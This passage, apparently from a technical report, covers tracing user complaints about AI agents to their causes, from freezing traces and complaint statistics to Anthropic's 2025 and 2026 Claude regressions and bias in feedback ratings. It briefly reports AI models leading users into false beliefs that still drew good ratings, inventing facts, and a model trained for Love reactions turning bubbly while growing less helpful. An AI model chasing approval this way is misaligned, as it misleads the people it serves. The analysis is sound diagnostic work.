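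Support tickets and emails are harder to match. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI lets users include a conversation identifier when they report a problem. Without one, the team can use the customer's account and the approximate time to list possible sessions, then ask the customer which one it was. The team should first confirm that the person writing owns the account, because otherwise someone could use a complaint to read another person's conversations.

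#### Freeze it before reading it

Freezing a trace means exempting it from deletion. Software should do this as soon as the complaint arrives, because the retention window keeps running while the complaint waits in a queue. On the example service, freezing the trace behind every complaint would take about 190 MB a day, so nobody needs to decide first which complaints are serious. LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* states that traces can't be recovered, whether they expired on schedule or someone deleted them.

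If the spans only refer to content in a separate store, the team has to freeze that content too. It also needs the texts behind the version numbers, such as the system prompt and the returns policy as they stood that day. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, argues that a log anyone can edit is not evidence. To make edits detectable, the team can calculate a cryptographic hash of the frozen trace, a short code that will no longer match the contents if someone alters them. The team has to store the hash where people who can edit the trace cannot reach it.

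Engineers can also freeze a trace by accident. According to *Data Retention Periods*, the monitoring vendor Datadog keeps indexed spans for 15 or 30 days but keeps any trace that someone has viewed for as long as the customer's account exists. An engineer who opens a sensitive conversation out of curiosity may therefore preserve it for years.

#### Collect earlier sessions and sub-agent traces

The cause may lie outside the session that led to the complaint. A chatbot with a memory can repeat a mistake it saved a week earlier, so the team should also freeze the user's recent sessions, or at least those that wrote to the memory. LangSmith can apply a retention rule to a whole thread, which extends how long it keeps every trace in that thread.

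Earlier sessions also expire earlier. To look back over a period *B* before each session, the team needs *D* + *B* ≤ *W*. On the example service, looking back a week without losing any more complaints would take a 37-day window and 7.4 TB of storage.

Sometimes the cause is in another user's session, so Hindsight lets a trigger specify other traces to collect. In one test, Zhang and colleagues sent ten resource-intensive requests to a file system, which delayed the requests queued behind them. The trigger fired on one of the delayed requests and also collected the ten requests before it, including one of the heavy ones. Pandey and Singh tested a gateway that mixed up conversations in a shared store. After a complaint about that gateway, the complainant's own trace would contain fragments of other conversations, but investigators would need the traces of sessions running at the same moment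 to find where the fragments came from.

An agent may also pass parts of its task to sub-agents, each with its own trace. As with Hindsight's breadcrumbs, the main agent's span should record the identifier of each sub-agent's trace, and each sub-agent's trace should record where its request came from, so that the team can start from either end. If another company runs the sub-agent, the team should ask that company to preserve its trace the same day, since its retention window may be shorter.

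The team should keep incomplete traces and mark the gaps, because a single surviving span, such as the search in the headphone session, can be enough to explain the whole failure. Zhang and colleagues treat a trace with a missing part as practically worthless, which is too strict for AI agents.

Ezell and colleagues point out that some evidence is not in the agent's logs. This includes settings on the user's computer and the state of a tool before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Carts and settings change quickly, so the team should immediately save what it can reach and ask the user for the rest.

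#### Collect comparison sessions

The frozen trace of a complaint will contain many details that could look suspicious. To find out which are unusual, an engineer needs to compare it with sessions that drew no complaint. These should have the same model, prompt version, tools, experiment group and server pool, and come from about the same time. For the headphone complaint, they should also be about returns. If most of them also retrieved last year's policy, the fault affects far more people than the one who complained.

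The team should draw these sessions at random from all that match, and do so promptly, because they expire too. Keeping twenty for each complaint would take 3.8 GB a day on the example service, or less if complaints about the same configuration share one set. If the complaint arrives after the window has closed, the team can draw some comparisons from the 0.1% head sample, provided it keeps that sample for longer. The sample contains only 1,000 sessions a day, so a configuration used in 1% of sessions would have about ten. The team also needs permission to read these sessions, and without it can use only their metadata.

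The team should label sessions that drew no complaint "no complaint" rather than "good", because some of them are failures. On the example service, nearly 2% of these sessions are failures, so a random set of 20 has about a 33% chance of including at least one. That chance would be much higher if the configuration itself were at fault.

### Complaints that name no session

A public post often gives no account name or identifier, only a screenshot and a rough time. The simplest step is to reply and ask for the conversation identifier in private. If the author does not answer, the team can search stored outputs for the exact words in the screenshot. To protect other users, the search can return only the identifiers of matching sessions. A match confirms that the screenshot is genuine, but the lack of a match proves little once the retention window has closed.

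If the post has no usable quotation, metadata can narrow the search. Suppose someone writes in Danish that a shop's agent has "just" given them the wrong returns policy. The example service handles about 41,700 sessions an hour. If 2% of them are in Danish and 5% of those look up a returns policy (both percentages are made up), about 42 sessions remain, which is few enough to review if the team has permission. A vaguer post could leave thousands.

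When many people post complaints at once, the team can look for a period instead of a single session. *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures* (2021) describes how the website Down Detector counts public reports about internet services in 15-minute steps and declares a failure when the count rises rapidly above its usual level. A developer can do the same with posts about its product, then freeze a random sample of sessions from the surge and another from just before it.

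The example service shows how large a fault has to be before this works. It receives about ten complaints every 15 minutes. If they arrive independently, chance will move that count by about three in either direction, so an extra ten would stand out. If 3% of visible failures lead to a complaint, ten extra complaints mean about 330 extra visible failures in those 15 minutes, or 3% of all sessions. A silent fault of any size would not produce a surge, because the users it affects complain no more often than satisfied users do. A surge in public posts would require an even larger fault, since few people who complain do so in public.

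The developer's dashboards may show nothing during a surge of complaints. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compared failures that the operators of GitHub and Amazon's cloud service reported with those that users reported to a public site. The two lists shared some major failures but overlapped very little overall. A dashboard that shows no failure is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a cluster of posts, and the team should freeze the sample before debating whether the problem is real.

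## Work from complaints to a cause

Sometimes one trace is enough. An engineer who opens the headphone trace will find last year's returns policy in span 5 and can remove it from the search index the same day. It is harder when people complain that an agent has become forgetful or careless. No single step in the trace may look wrong, and a few people make the same complaint on any ordinary day. The team then has to compare counts of complaints and groups of traces, in this order:

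1. Establish the normal complaint rate.
2. Test whether complaints have risen above it.
3. Split the complaints by configuration, such as model version or server pool.
4. Compare the traces behind the complaints with the comparison sessions, or matched controls, saved alongside them.
5. Reproduce the failure.
6. Fix it.
7. Check that complaints fall.

### Establish the normal complaint rate

The team should divide complaints by sessions, because twice the traffic will produce about twice as many complaints even when nothing is wrong. The example service normally gets 943 complaints per million sessions. A real service needs a separate normal rate for each day of the week, since Sunday users may complain more or less than Monday users.

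The team should count each complaint under the date of its session, because a complaint made on Friday about Monday's session is evidence about Monday's software. Recent days will look too good at first because some of their complaints haven't arrived yet, so the team should compare yesterday's count with each earlier day's count as it stood one day later.

The baseline should also come from a period before the suspected fault. If the team compares each day with the previous week, a fault that grows slowly will raise the baseline along with the count.

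### Test for a rise, then split by configuration

Suppose one server pool handles 0.8% of the example service's sessions, or 8,000 a day, and a fault makes 800 of them fail visibly. Users report 3% of visible failures, so the fault adds about 24 complaints a day.

If complaints arrive independently and at a steady rate, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, the typical size of the random variation, is the square root of the expected count.

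| | Expected complaints | Standard deviation | Extra complaints | Extra, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole service | 943 | 30.7 | 24 | 0.8 |
| Affected pool | 7.5 | 2.7 | 24 | 8.7 |

Across the whole service, 24 extra complaints are within normal daily variation, but in the pool, chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in a billion days. Counting the pool's complaints separately excludes about 935 unrelated ones, which account for nearly all the random variation.

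Splitting the complaints works better than waiting for more of them. Over *n* days, the extra complaints grow in proportion to *n* and the random variation grows in proportion to √*n*, so the service-wide total would take about 15 days to rise three standard deviations above normal.

Each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm. If the service has 125 pools of this size and the team investigates any pool with 17 or more complaints in a day, it will investigate a false alarm about every four days. With a threshold of 21, false alarms come about twice a year, and the team would still have a 98% chance of catching this fault on its first day. Splitting by prompt version, language and customer adds more tests and requires a higher threshold. The team can also treat the first alarm as a lead and test it on the next day's complaints.

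### Why real complaint counts vary more

The Poisson calculation assumes that complaints are independent, but an outage can prompt thousands of people to complain at once. NDTV Profit's *Claude Outage* reports that Downdetector had more than 11,113 reports about Anthropic's Claude by 7:47 a.m. Pacific Time on 29 September 2026, 26 minutes after Anthropic opened its investigation. A widely shared post can also bring in complaints about old problems, and a new feedback button can permanently raise the complaint rate.

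Suppose such influences move the example service's complaint rate up or down by 10% on a typical day, independently of the day before. The standard deviation of the total then rises from 31 to 99, and detecting the pool fault from the total would take about five months instead of 15 days. The standard deviation of the pool's own count rises only from 2.7 to 2.8, and the extra complaints still put that count more than eight standard deviations above normal.

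The team can remove most of the shared variation by looking at the pool's share of complaints, which the fault raises from its normal 0.8% to about 3.3%. According to Outlook Business' *Claude Down! Users Report Outage Across Chat, Code And API*, 41% of the problems reported to Downdetector during an outage on 24 August 2026 involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 31% involved the chat service. To interpret the 41%, an investigator would need to know Claude Code's share on a normal day.

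Repeat complaints distort the counts more in a small group. One customer who reports 24 sessions would look exactly like the pool fault, so the team should count people as well as complaints. It should also set its thresholds from its own past counts and treat the Poisson figure as the least variation it can expect.

### Compare complaints with matched controls

The split shows where the fault occurs but not why. Suppose the fault affects only sessions in which the user attached a file, which make up a tenth of the pool's sessions. The team reads the 31 traces behind a day's complaints, along with 120 chosen at random from the traces in the same pool that drew no complaints.

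| | With an attachment | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Drew a complaint | 24 | 7 |
| Drew no complaint | 12 | 108 |

Attachments appear in 77% of the traces that drew complaints and 10% of the controls, so they are a strong lead. The 12 controls with attachments also failed, although nobody reported them, so they give engineers more examples of the fault to read. Reviewers should not know which traces drew complaints, because they tend to see faults where they expect them.

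Controls should match the complaints on everything except the feature under test. If the team had chosen only controls with attachments, it would have found no difference in attachments. For the same reason, the team can't use controls from the same pool to tell whether the pool matters. To test the pool, it needs a second set of controls with attachments on other pools.

### Reproduce, fix and check

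The engineer now replays the frozen requests with the same settings on the affected pool and on another one. If the requests fail only on the affected pool, that result is stronger evidence than any comparison of past sessions, because only the pool differs.

Reproducing an intermittent fault takes repeated attempts. If the fault recurs with probability *p* on each replay, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* replays is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that recurs one time in ten, it takes 29 replays to reach a 95% chance, so a few clean replays do not rule out a suspected cause.

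When the fault began with a recent change, undoing that change is often the fastest fix, and it also tests the diagnosis. In the example, the pool's complaints should fall from about 31 a day to 7.5. Once all the complaints about the first day after the fix are in, a count of 15 or fewer would be strong evidence that the fix worked, since a count that low would occur less than once in a thousand days if the fault remained. The team should also replay the failing requests, because complaints also fall when affected users give up and leave.

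### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025

In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's replies had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. The reports became more frequent and persistent, and in late August Anthropic opened an investigation and found three separate bugs.

The oldest routing fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally increased the misrouting. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a low rate per request can affect that many users, since at 0.8%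 a user who sent 45 independent requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock the misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%.

On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The fault produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters and obvious syntax errors in code. It affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

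The remaining bug affected how Anthropic's models choose each token. The models calculate probabilities across several chips and draw from the most likely candidates. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most likely token, and it added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code, believed it had solved the underlying problem and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding this separate bug, which was in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. That method sometimes gave completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

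#### Why evaluations and staff missed them

Anthropic tested changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and early releases to small groups. The evaluations missed the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Their results were also noisy, so a small decline was hard to distinguish from chance.

Staff knew that complaints were increasing online but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, nobody immediately linked the two. The bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, which together looked like random decline. Splitting the complaints by model, platform and server type might have separated them into recognisable groups. But Anthropic's privacy controls kept engineers from examining some of the sessions they needed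 to reproduce a bug.

Overlapping faults also make it easy to stop investigating too soon. In an early notice quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic blamed a single rollout for a 56.5-hour decline in Opus 4.1's quality that ended on 28 August. Anthropic had reversed that rollout, but the misrouting soon got much worse.

Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September and rolled back the token-selection change for Haiku 3.5 the same day. It rolled back that change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that matched the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too as a precaution. That was reasonable given how inconsistently the bug behaved, but it means nobody knows whether Sonnet 4 was affected.

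### Three Claude Code changes in 2026

A similar sequence began in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the models. Anthropic quickly confirmed that the problems did not affect its API, which other companies' programs use to reach the models. That ruled out a large part of the system, but early complaints were again hard to distinguish from normal variation, and at first neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems.

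Anthropic made the first change deliberately. On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. Long thinking had sometimes made the program appear frozen, and in internal tests medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, and on 7 April it reversed the decision. The complaints revealed that Anthropic had misjudged what its customers wanted, rather than a bug in the software.

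#### The reasoning-history bug

Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model can refer to its reasons for each edit. Anthropic also caches recently processed input, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After an hour without activity, the cached input is gone, and the next request must process the whole conversation again. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning only once, when a user returned to such a session, to reduce the amount of processing.

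Instead, the program deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning behind its current step. It kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The deletions also made later requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes caused separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

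The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

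Anthropic calls idle sessions a "corner case". Willison (2026) wrote that he often leaves sessions for an hour or longer, and that he had 11 of them open at the time. The fault would have been common for people who work as he does, and grouping complaints by the longest pause in the session could have exposed it.

Anthropic later ran its code-review tool on the faulty change. When given enough of the surrounding code, the tool found the bug using Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6.

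#### The prompt change and the 3% drop

On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

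A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model passes 70% of the tasks in a 200-task evaluation, its score has a standard error of about three percentage points.

A team should also check that a fix has reached its users. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one Reddit user found the length instructions still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. The user reported better output after applying a workaround, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression is weak evidence.

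### What users found in their own logs

Claude Code stores session logs on the user's computer, so customers could do some of the investigation themselves. VentureBeat reported that on 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed a public complaint backed by such logs. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, who published it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). He had Claude write the report.

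The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April. It measures what the agent did, so it does not depend only on the user's impressions.

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

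These are good measures for a complaint investigation because a developer could calculate them for every session from metadata. But the comparison has weaknesses. The percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the first period, against about 15,000 in the last. The user also ran one to three simultaneous sessions in February but ten or more in March, on more projects, so the work changed along with the software. The analysis also counts how often a script stopped the agent from quitting early, which was 173 times after 8 March and never before. The user wrote the script in response to the early quitting, so the earlier zero is not a fair baseline.

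The analysis attributed the decline to reduced thinking, and linked the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny that this change affected only the display, and that the reasoning's absence from local logs had probably skewed the analysis. That can't explain the whole result, because the logs show the reasoning as fully visible until 4 March, and the estimated amount of it had already fallen by 67% in late February. Cherny named another possible cause, Claude Code's switch on 9 February to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to think.

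#### Five complaints on Hacker News

Cherny then asked dissatisfied users to submit a report and post its identifier, and one user posted five. Cherny read the five transcripts and checked the telemetry, which showed that the user had used high effort on every request, so the lower default was not the cause. He also found that the turns in which Claude had invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

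This was a very small comparison with controls, but the controls were good because they came from the same sessions. Cherny suggested that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and recommended turning it off. The same user did so and still reported similar failures, while another user said it made a huge difference. The telemetry produced a promising lead within hours, but these two reports were not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

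#### How far the postmortem bore them out

Anthropic's account confirms that Claude Code had got worse, and the lower effort from 4 March fits the shallower reasoning that Vanik measured that month. The account does not explain the earlier decline. Files read per edit had fallen to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change in the postmortem, and adaptive thinking is not among the three causes it lists. InfoQ says the symptoms in the analysis closely match those causes, but that the postmortem does not verify every claim. The logs end on 1 April, so they cover only a week of the reasoning-history bug and none of the period after the prompt change of 16 April.

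The logs also give little support to a popular suspicion that Anthropic cut quality at busy times. After 8 March, the estimated amount of reasoning was 18% lower outside US working hours than during them. Vanik nevertheless concludes that load affected reasoning, based partly on late-night peaks, one of which is calculated from 13 blocks of reasoning.

*I Scanned 95 Days of My Claude Code Logs* (recca0120, 2026), a separate analysis of cost, reported that on 6 March Anthropic cut the time input stays cached from an hour to five minutes, and that a second reduction, for sub-agents, began on 9 April. Anthropic attributed fast-draining usage limits to a bug it released on 26 March, but that bug cannot explain a change made 20 days earlier. The postmortem mentions neither reduction.

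### What the complaints achieved and how long it took

In both years, complaints started the investigation when evaluations had shown nothing wrong. In 2026 Anthropic said that people who used the `/feedback` command or posted specific, reproducible examples ultimately allowed it to identify and fix the problems. This is the company's own account, but it fits the sequence of events. The prompt change is a partial exception because Anthropic found it with a broader evaluation, though complaints had started that investigation.

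| Fault | Began | Fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Token selection (Haiku 3.5) | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Lost reasoning history | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Limits on reply length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

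The routing fix didn't reach every platform until 18 September, so some customers waited longer than the table suggests. The misrouting lasted longer than the faults with the clearest symptoms, such as foreign characters in English text. Most users would have experienced the misrouting only as an occasional worse answer.

Customers also had to wait for an explanation. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 14 April 2026) reported that Cherny attributed the change in effort to user feedback about token use. It also quotes a research manager at Microsoft who had set effort to the maximum and still found Claude Code "extremely sloppy". His complaint was useful evidence because the lower default could not explain it. After the postmortem, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) described users who felt "gaslit" because Anthropic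 had at first implied that they were largely to blame. *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (LeadDev, 2026) argues that developers need information during an incident, not only weeks afterwards. Acknowledging an unexplained rise in complaints would also encourage people to send examples while their traces still exist.

#### The remedies

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality evaluations on its live systems, and tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. It also added tests for unexpected characters. The 2026 faults show that Anthropic still had trouble distinguishing early complaints from noise. Those faults appeared in Claude Code, a different part of the system, so they aren't evidence that the earlier measures failed.

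The 2026 remedies focus on releases. More of Anthropic's staff will use the public version of Claude Code, and every change to its system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model. Changes that might reduce intelligence will get a longer trial and a gradual release.

Gradual releases also make complaints more informative, provided that the developer assigns sessions at random and records which version each one used. Suppose the example service gives a new prompt to a random 10% of its sessions. That group would normally produce about 94 complaints a day, with a Poisson standard deviation of 9.7. A rise of three standard deviations would take 29 extra complaints, or about 970 extra visible failures. The team could therefore notice within a day that the new prompt had broken 1% of the group's sessions, before releasing it to the other 90%.

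Anthropic has also returned to the problem of idle sessions. According to notes by dsebastien, since October 2026 Claude Code has condensed a long conversation into a summary after about 54 idle minutes, shortly before the cache expires. The summary can omit details the agent needs later, so complaints about forgetfulness after a break are worth counting separately.

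## Correct for who complains

A rise in complaints can show that something has changed, but a team can't tell from it how often its service fails. To estimate a failure rate from ratings, the team has to correct for selection bias, which requires knowing how much more willing people are to rate a bad session than a good one.

### How often people give feedback

Few companies publish their feedback rates. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers Google's coding assistant Cider Chat, which 372 developers used over nine weeks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues counted "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to replies. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) gives figures for BlenderBot, an older Meta chatbot with thumbs buttons.

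| Product | Kind of feedback | Share of messages | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cider Chat | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% | 2% |
| Meta AI | Love reaction | 0.1% | Not given |
| BlenderBot | Thumbs up or down | 4.8% | 19% |

Feedback rates depend heavily on whether you count messages or users. BlenderBot's users rated fewer than one message in 20, but 31% of users rated at least one. For current products, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites another study's figure that 1–3% of users give feedback.

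*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Of those who had not sent feedback, 34.6% did not know they could, and 26.9% lacked the time or interest. Respondents were mostly young and male, but the survey can't show who is most likely to give feedback, because Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly in AI forums and looked for people who had given it. The survey also can't show how feedback differs between languages, because anyone recruited through the paid-survey site Prolific had to be fluent in English. A developer can count ratings per session in each language, but a low count might mean that users are reluctant to give feedback or that the answers are good.

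Feedback also varies with the task. Han and colleagues found that Love reactions clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bonded with the chatbot. Users often added one to end a conversation warmly. They seldom gave one to a refusal, even when the chatbot was right to refuse.

Serious harm does not reliably produce bad ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 563,612 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. An AI classifier picked out conversations in which a user had apparently come to believe something false because of Claude, and users rated these more favourably than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, which suggests that users marked Claude down when they recognised the harm.

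The balance of praise and criticism also depends on the channel. Of the Claude ratings in that study, 79.8% were positive. But *WildFeedback* (2024), which looked at what users typed to ChatGPT, found signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and signs of satisfaction in 5,447. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and likewise found that praise was rare and criticism common in later messages. This is probably because a satisfied user can leave, while a dissatisfied one has to say what is wrong to get a better answer. Some of the praise Liu and colleagues found was for answers the model should have refused to give.

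### How unequal rates distort the average

Let *q* be the share of sessions that are good, *r*₊ the rate at which users rate good sessions, and *r*₋ the rate at which they rate bad ones. Suppose for now that users always give good sessions a thumbs-up and bad ones a thumbs-down. Then

positive share of ratings = *q r*₊ / (*q r*₊ + (1 − *q*) *r*₋).

If 830 of 1,000 sessions are good, and users rate 2% of the good sessions and 19% of the bad ones, the team can expect about 16.6 thumbs-up and 32.3 thumbs-down. Only 34% of the ratings are positive, although 83% of the sessions are good, because users rate bad sessions 9.5 times as often as good ones.

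It is easier to see what matters if we write *p* for the positive share and *κ* for the ratio *r*₋/*r*₊. The formula then becomes

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (1/*κ*) × *q*/(1 − *q*).

The error does not depend on the overall feedback rate. If a new button doubles both *r*₊ and *r*₋, the team gets twice as many ratings, but the error stays the same.

BlenderBot allows a rough check against real data, because crowdworkers also judged a sample of messages that no user had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, so 54% of ratings were positive. The crowdworkers judged 82.5% of the unrated messages good. If that figure holds for all messages, *κ* was about 4. The estimate is rough because users and crowdworkers often disagreed. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), an earlier evaluation, crowdworkers agreed with only 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes.

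#### Comparing two averages

Comparing one month with another cancels the bias if *κ* stays the same, but *κ* can change as the users or their tasks change. The positive share of Claude's ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. If *κ* was constant, the odds of a good conversation nearly doubled. The same rise would appear if quality had not changed and *κ* had nearly halved, for instance because frustrated users had left. The mix of tasks did change, with software development making up a shrinking share of the rated conversations.

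Comparisons are safer when the developer randomly assigns users to two versions at the same time. Suppose 34% of ratings are positive for the old version and 40% for the new one. If *κ* is 9.5 for both, quality rose from 83% to about 86%. If *κ* is 1 for both, it rose from 34% to 40%. As long as *κ* is the same for both versions, the developer can tell which is better, but not by how much without knowing *κ*.

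Even that conclusion fails if the new version changes what people respond to. Han and colleagues trained a model to earn Love reactions and randomly assigned users to it or to the ordinary version. The most heavily trained version received 28% more Love reactions but scored lower on a separate measure of helpfulness. The most visible change was a bubblier tone, and the training could also teach a model to end replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

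### Why ratings alone cannot give the true quality

Suppose a team has 10,000 sessions with 170 thumbs-up and 330 thumbs-down. All three explanations below fit those counts exactly.

| Good sessions | Share of good sessions rated | Share of bad sessions rated | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 170 | 330 |
| 60% | 2.8% | 8.3% | 170 | 330 |
| 83% | 2.0% | 19.4% | 170 | 330 |

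The team has two counts and three unknowns, so no statistical method can determine which row is correct without further information. Collecting ten times as many sessions would multiply the counts by ten but would not rule out any of the three explanations.

At least 170 sessions were good and at least 330 were bad, so the true share of good sessions lies between 1.7% and 96.7%. That range is 95 percentage points wide because 95% of sessions have no rating. To narrow it to 40 points, the team would need ratings for 60% of sessions. It could ask users more often, but *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* cites earlier work suggesting that frequent requests can make users less satisfied. More thumbs ratings would also add little detail, since *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes this kind of feedback as noisy, sparse and mostly limited to accepting or rejecting a reply.

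### A correction that uses prior knowledge

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, try to supply the missing information. They work at Cisco, the networking company. Their method has three steps:

1. Software sorts all sessions into topics by the meaning of their text, whether or not anyone rated them.
2. A statistical model estimates the quality of each topic and the rates at which users rate its good and bad sessions. Where a topic has few ratings, the model relies more on the pattern across all topics.
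3. The method averages the topics' estimated quality, weighting each topic by its share of all sessions instead of its share of ratings.

If people rate coding sessions often and recipe sessions rarely, the plain average mostly reflects coding. Weighting by topic corrects this, but within coding, dissatisfied users may still be more likely to respond. To account for that, the model uses two starting assumptions, or priors: users probably rate around 7% of good sessions, and they rate bad sessions about 2.5 times as often. Both are loose enough for strong data to override them. The model includes no comparable assumption about quality.

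#### The simulated test

Morandi and Viswanathan tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four model answers to each prompt. They used 20,000 answers and counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as good. The sorting step could not place about half of the answers in any topic, so they dropped those. They took the share of good answers among all 20,000, which was 62.5%, as the true quality.

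A simulator, not real users, decided which of these answers received a rating. It used a different *κ* for each topic, drawn at random between 1 and an upper limit. The table gives the error in percentage points for the plain average, topic weighting without the priors, and the full method.

| Upper limit of *κ* | Plain average | Topic weighting only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
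| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

The abstract gives the full method's error as 4 to 13 points and the plain average's as 25 to 43. The first range matches the results, but the second should start at 2.5. When users rated good and bad answers equally often, the plain average was much more accurate than the full method, which corrected for a bias that didn't exist in that case.

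With an upper limit of 10, the four models without the priors missed the true quality by 22 to 33 points. One of them overestimated it, at 85%. In 50 repeated simulations, the 95% interval from topic weighting, one of the simpler models, was typically only 6 points wide and never contained the true quality. The full method's interval always contained it but was typically 40 points wide, which would be too wide to show whether a release had made the service 5 points worse.

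#### Where the priors come from

The test also favoured the full method. The simulator drew its basic response rates evenly between 2% and 12%, averaging 7%, which is where the method's prior is centred. With an upper limit of 10, the simulated users rated 16.7% of answers, while Morandi and Viswanathan put the rate in real products at 0.5% to 5%. The simulated users also never gave a good answer a thumbs-down or a bad one a thumbs-up.

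For a real service, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from the team's own counts. As a shortcut, the team assumes that half its sessions are good, which makes *κ* equal to the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up. But putting that value into the formula above gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *κ* × *p*/(1 − *p*) = (down/up) × (up/down) = 1,

so the estimated quality is 50% whatever the ratings say. The full model has some freedom to move away from 50% because its priors are loose, but the ratings give it little reason to do so.

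Morandi and Viswanathan deny that the procedure is circular. They argue that the implied priors change only modestly if true quality is anywhere between 30% and 70%, a range they call wider than is reasonable for a commercial product. Yet their opening example is a commercial service whose ratings suggested 34% quality and whose true quality was 83%. With their default *κ* of 2.5, the formula turns 34% into 56%. The shortcut gives a *κ* of 1.9, but reaching 83% would take about 9.5.

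The 34% and 83% figures come from a filing that Morandi and a colleague, S. Gupta, published in 2025 to describe the method. They illustrate how large the bias could be, but no independent team has confirmed them.

The paper is right about the underlying problem, and its most useful suggestion is to check the estimate against a small set of sessions whose quality people have judged, which a random audit can supply. Even a perfect correction for response rates would put the example service's quality at 98.5% instead of the true 98%, because users have no reason to mark down the 5,000 silent failures.

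### What medicine knows about unreported reactions

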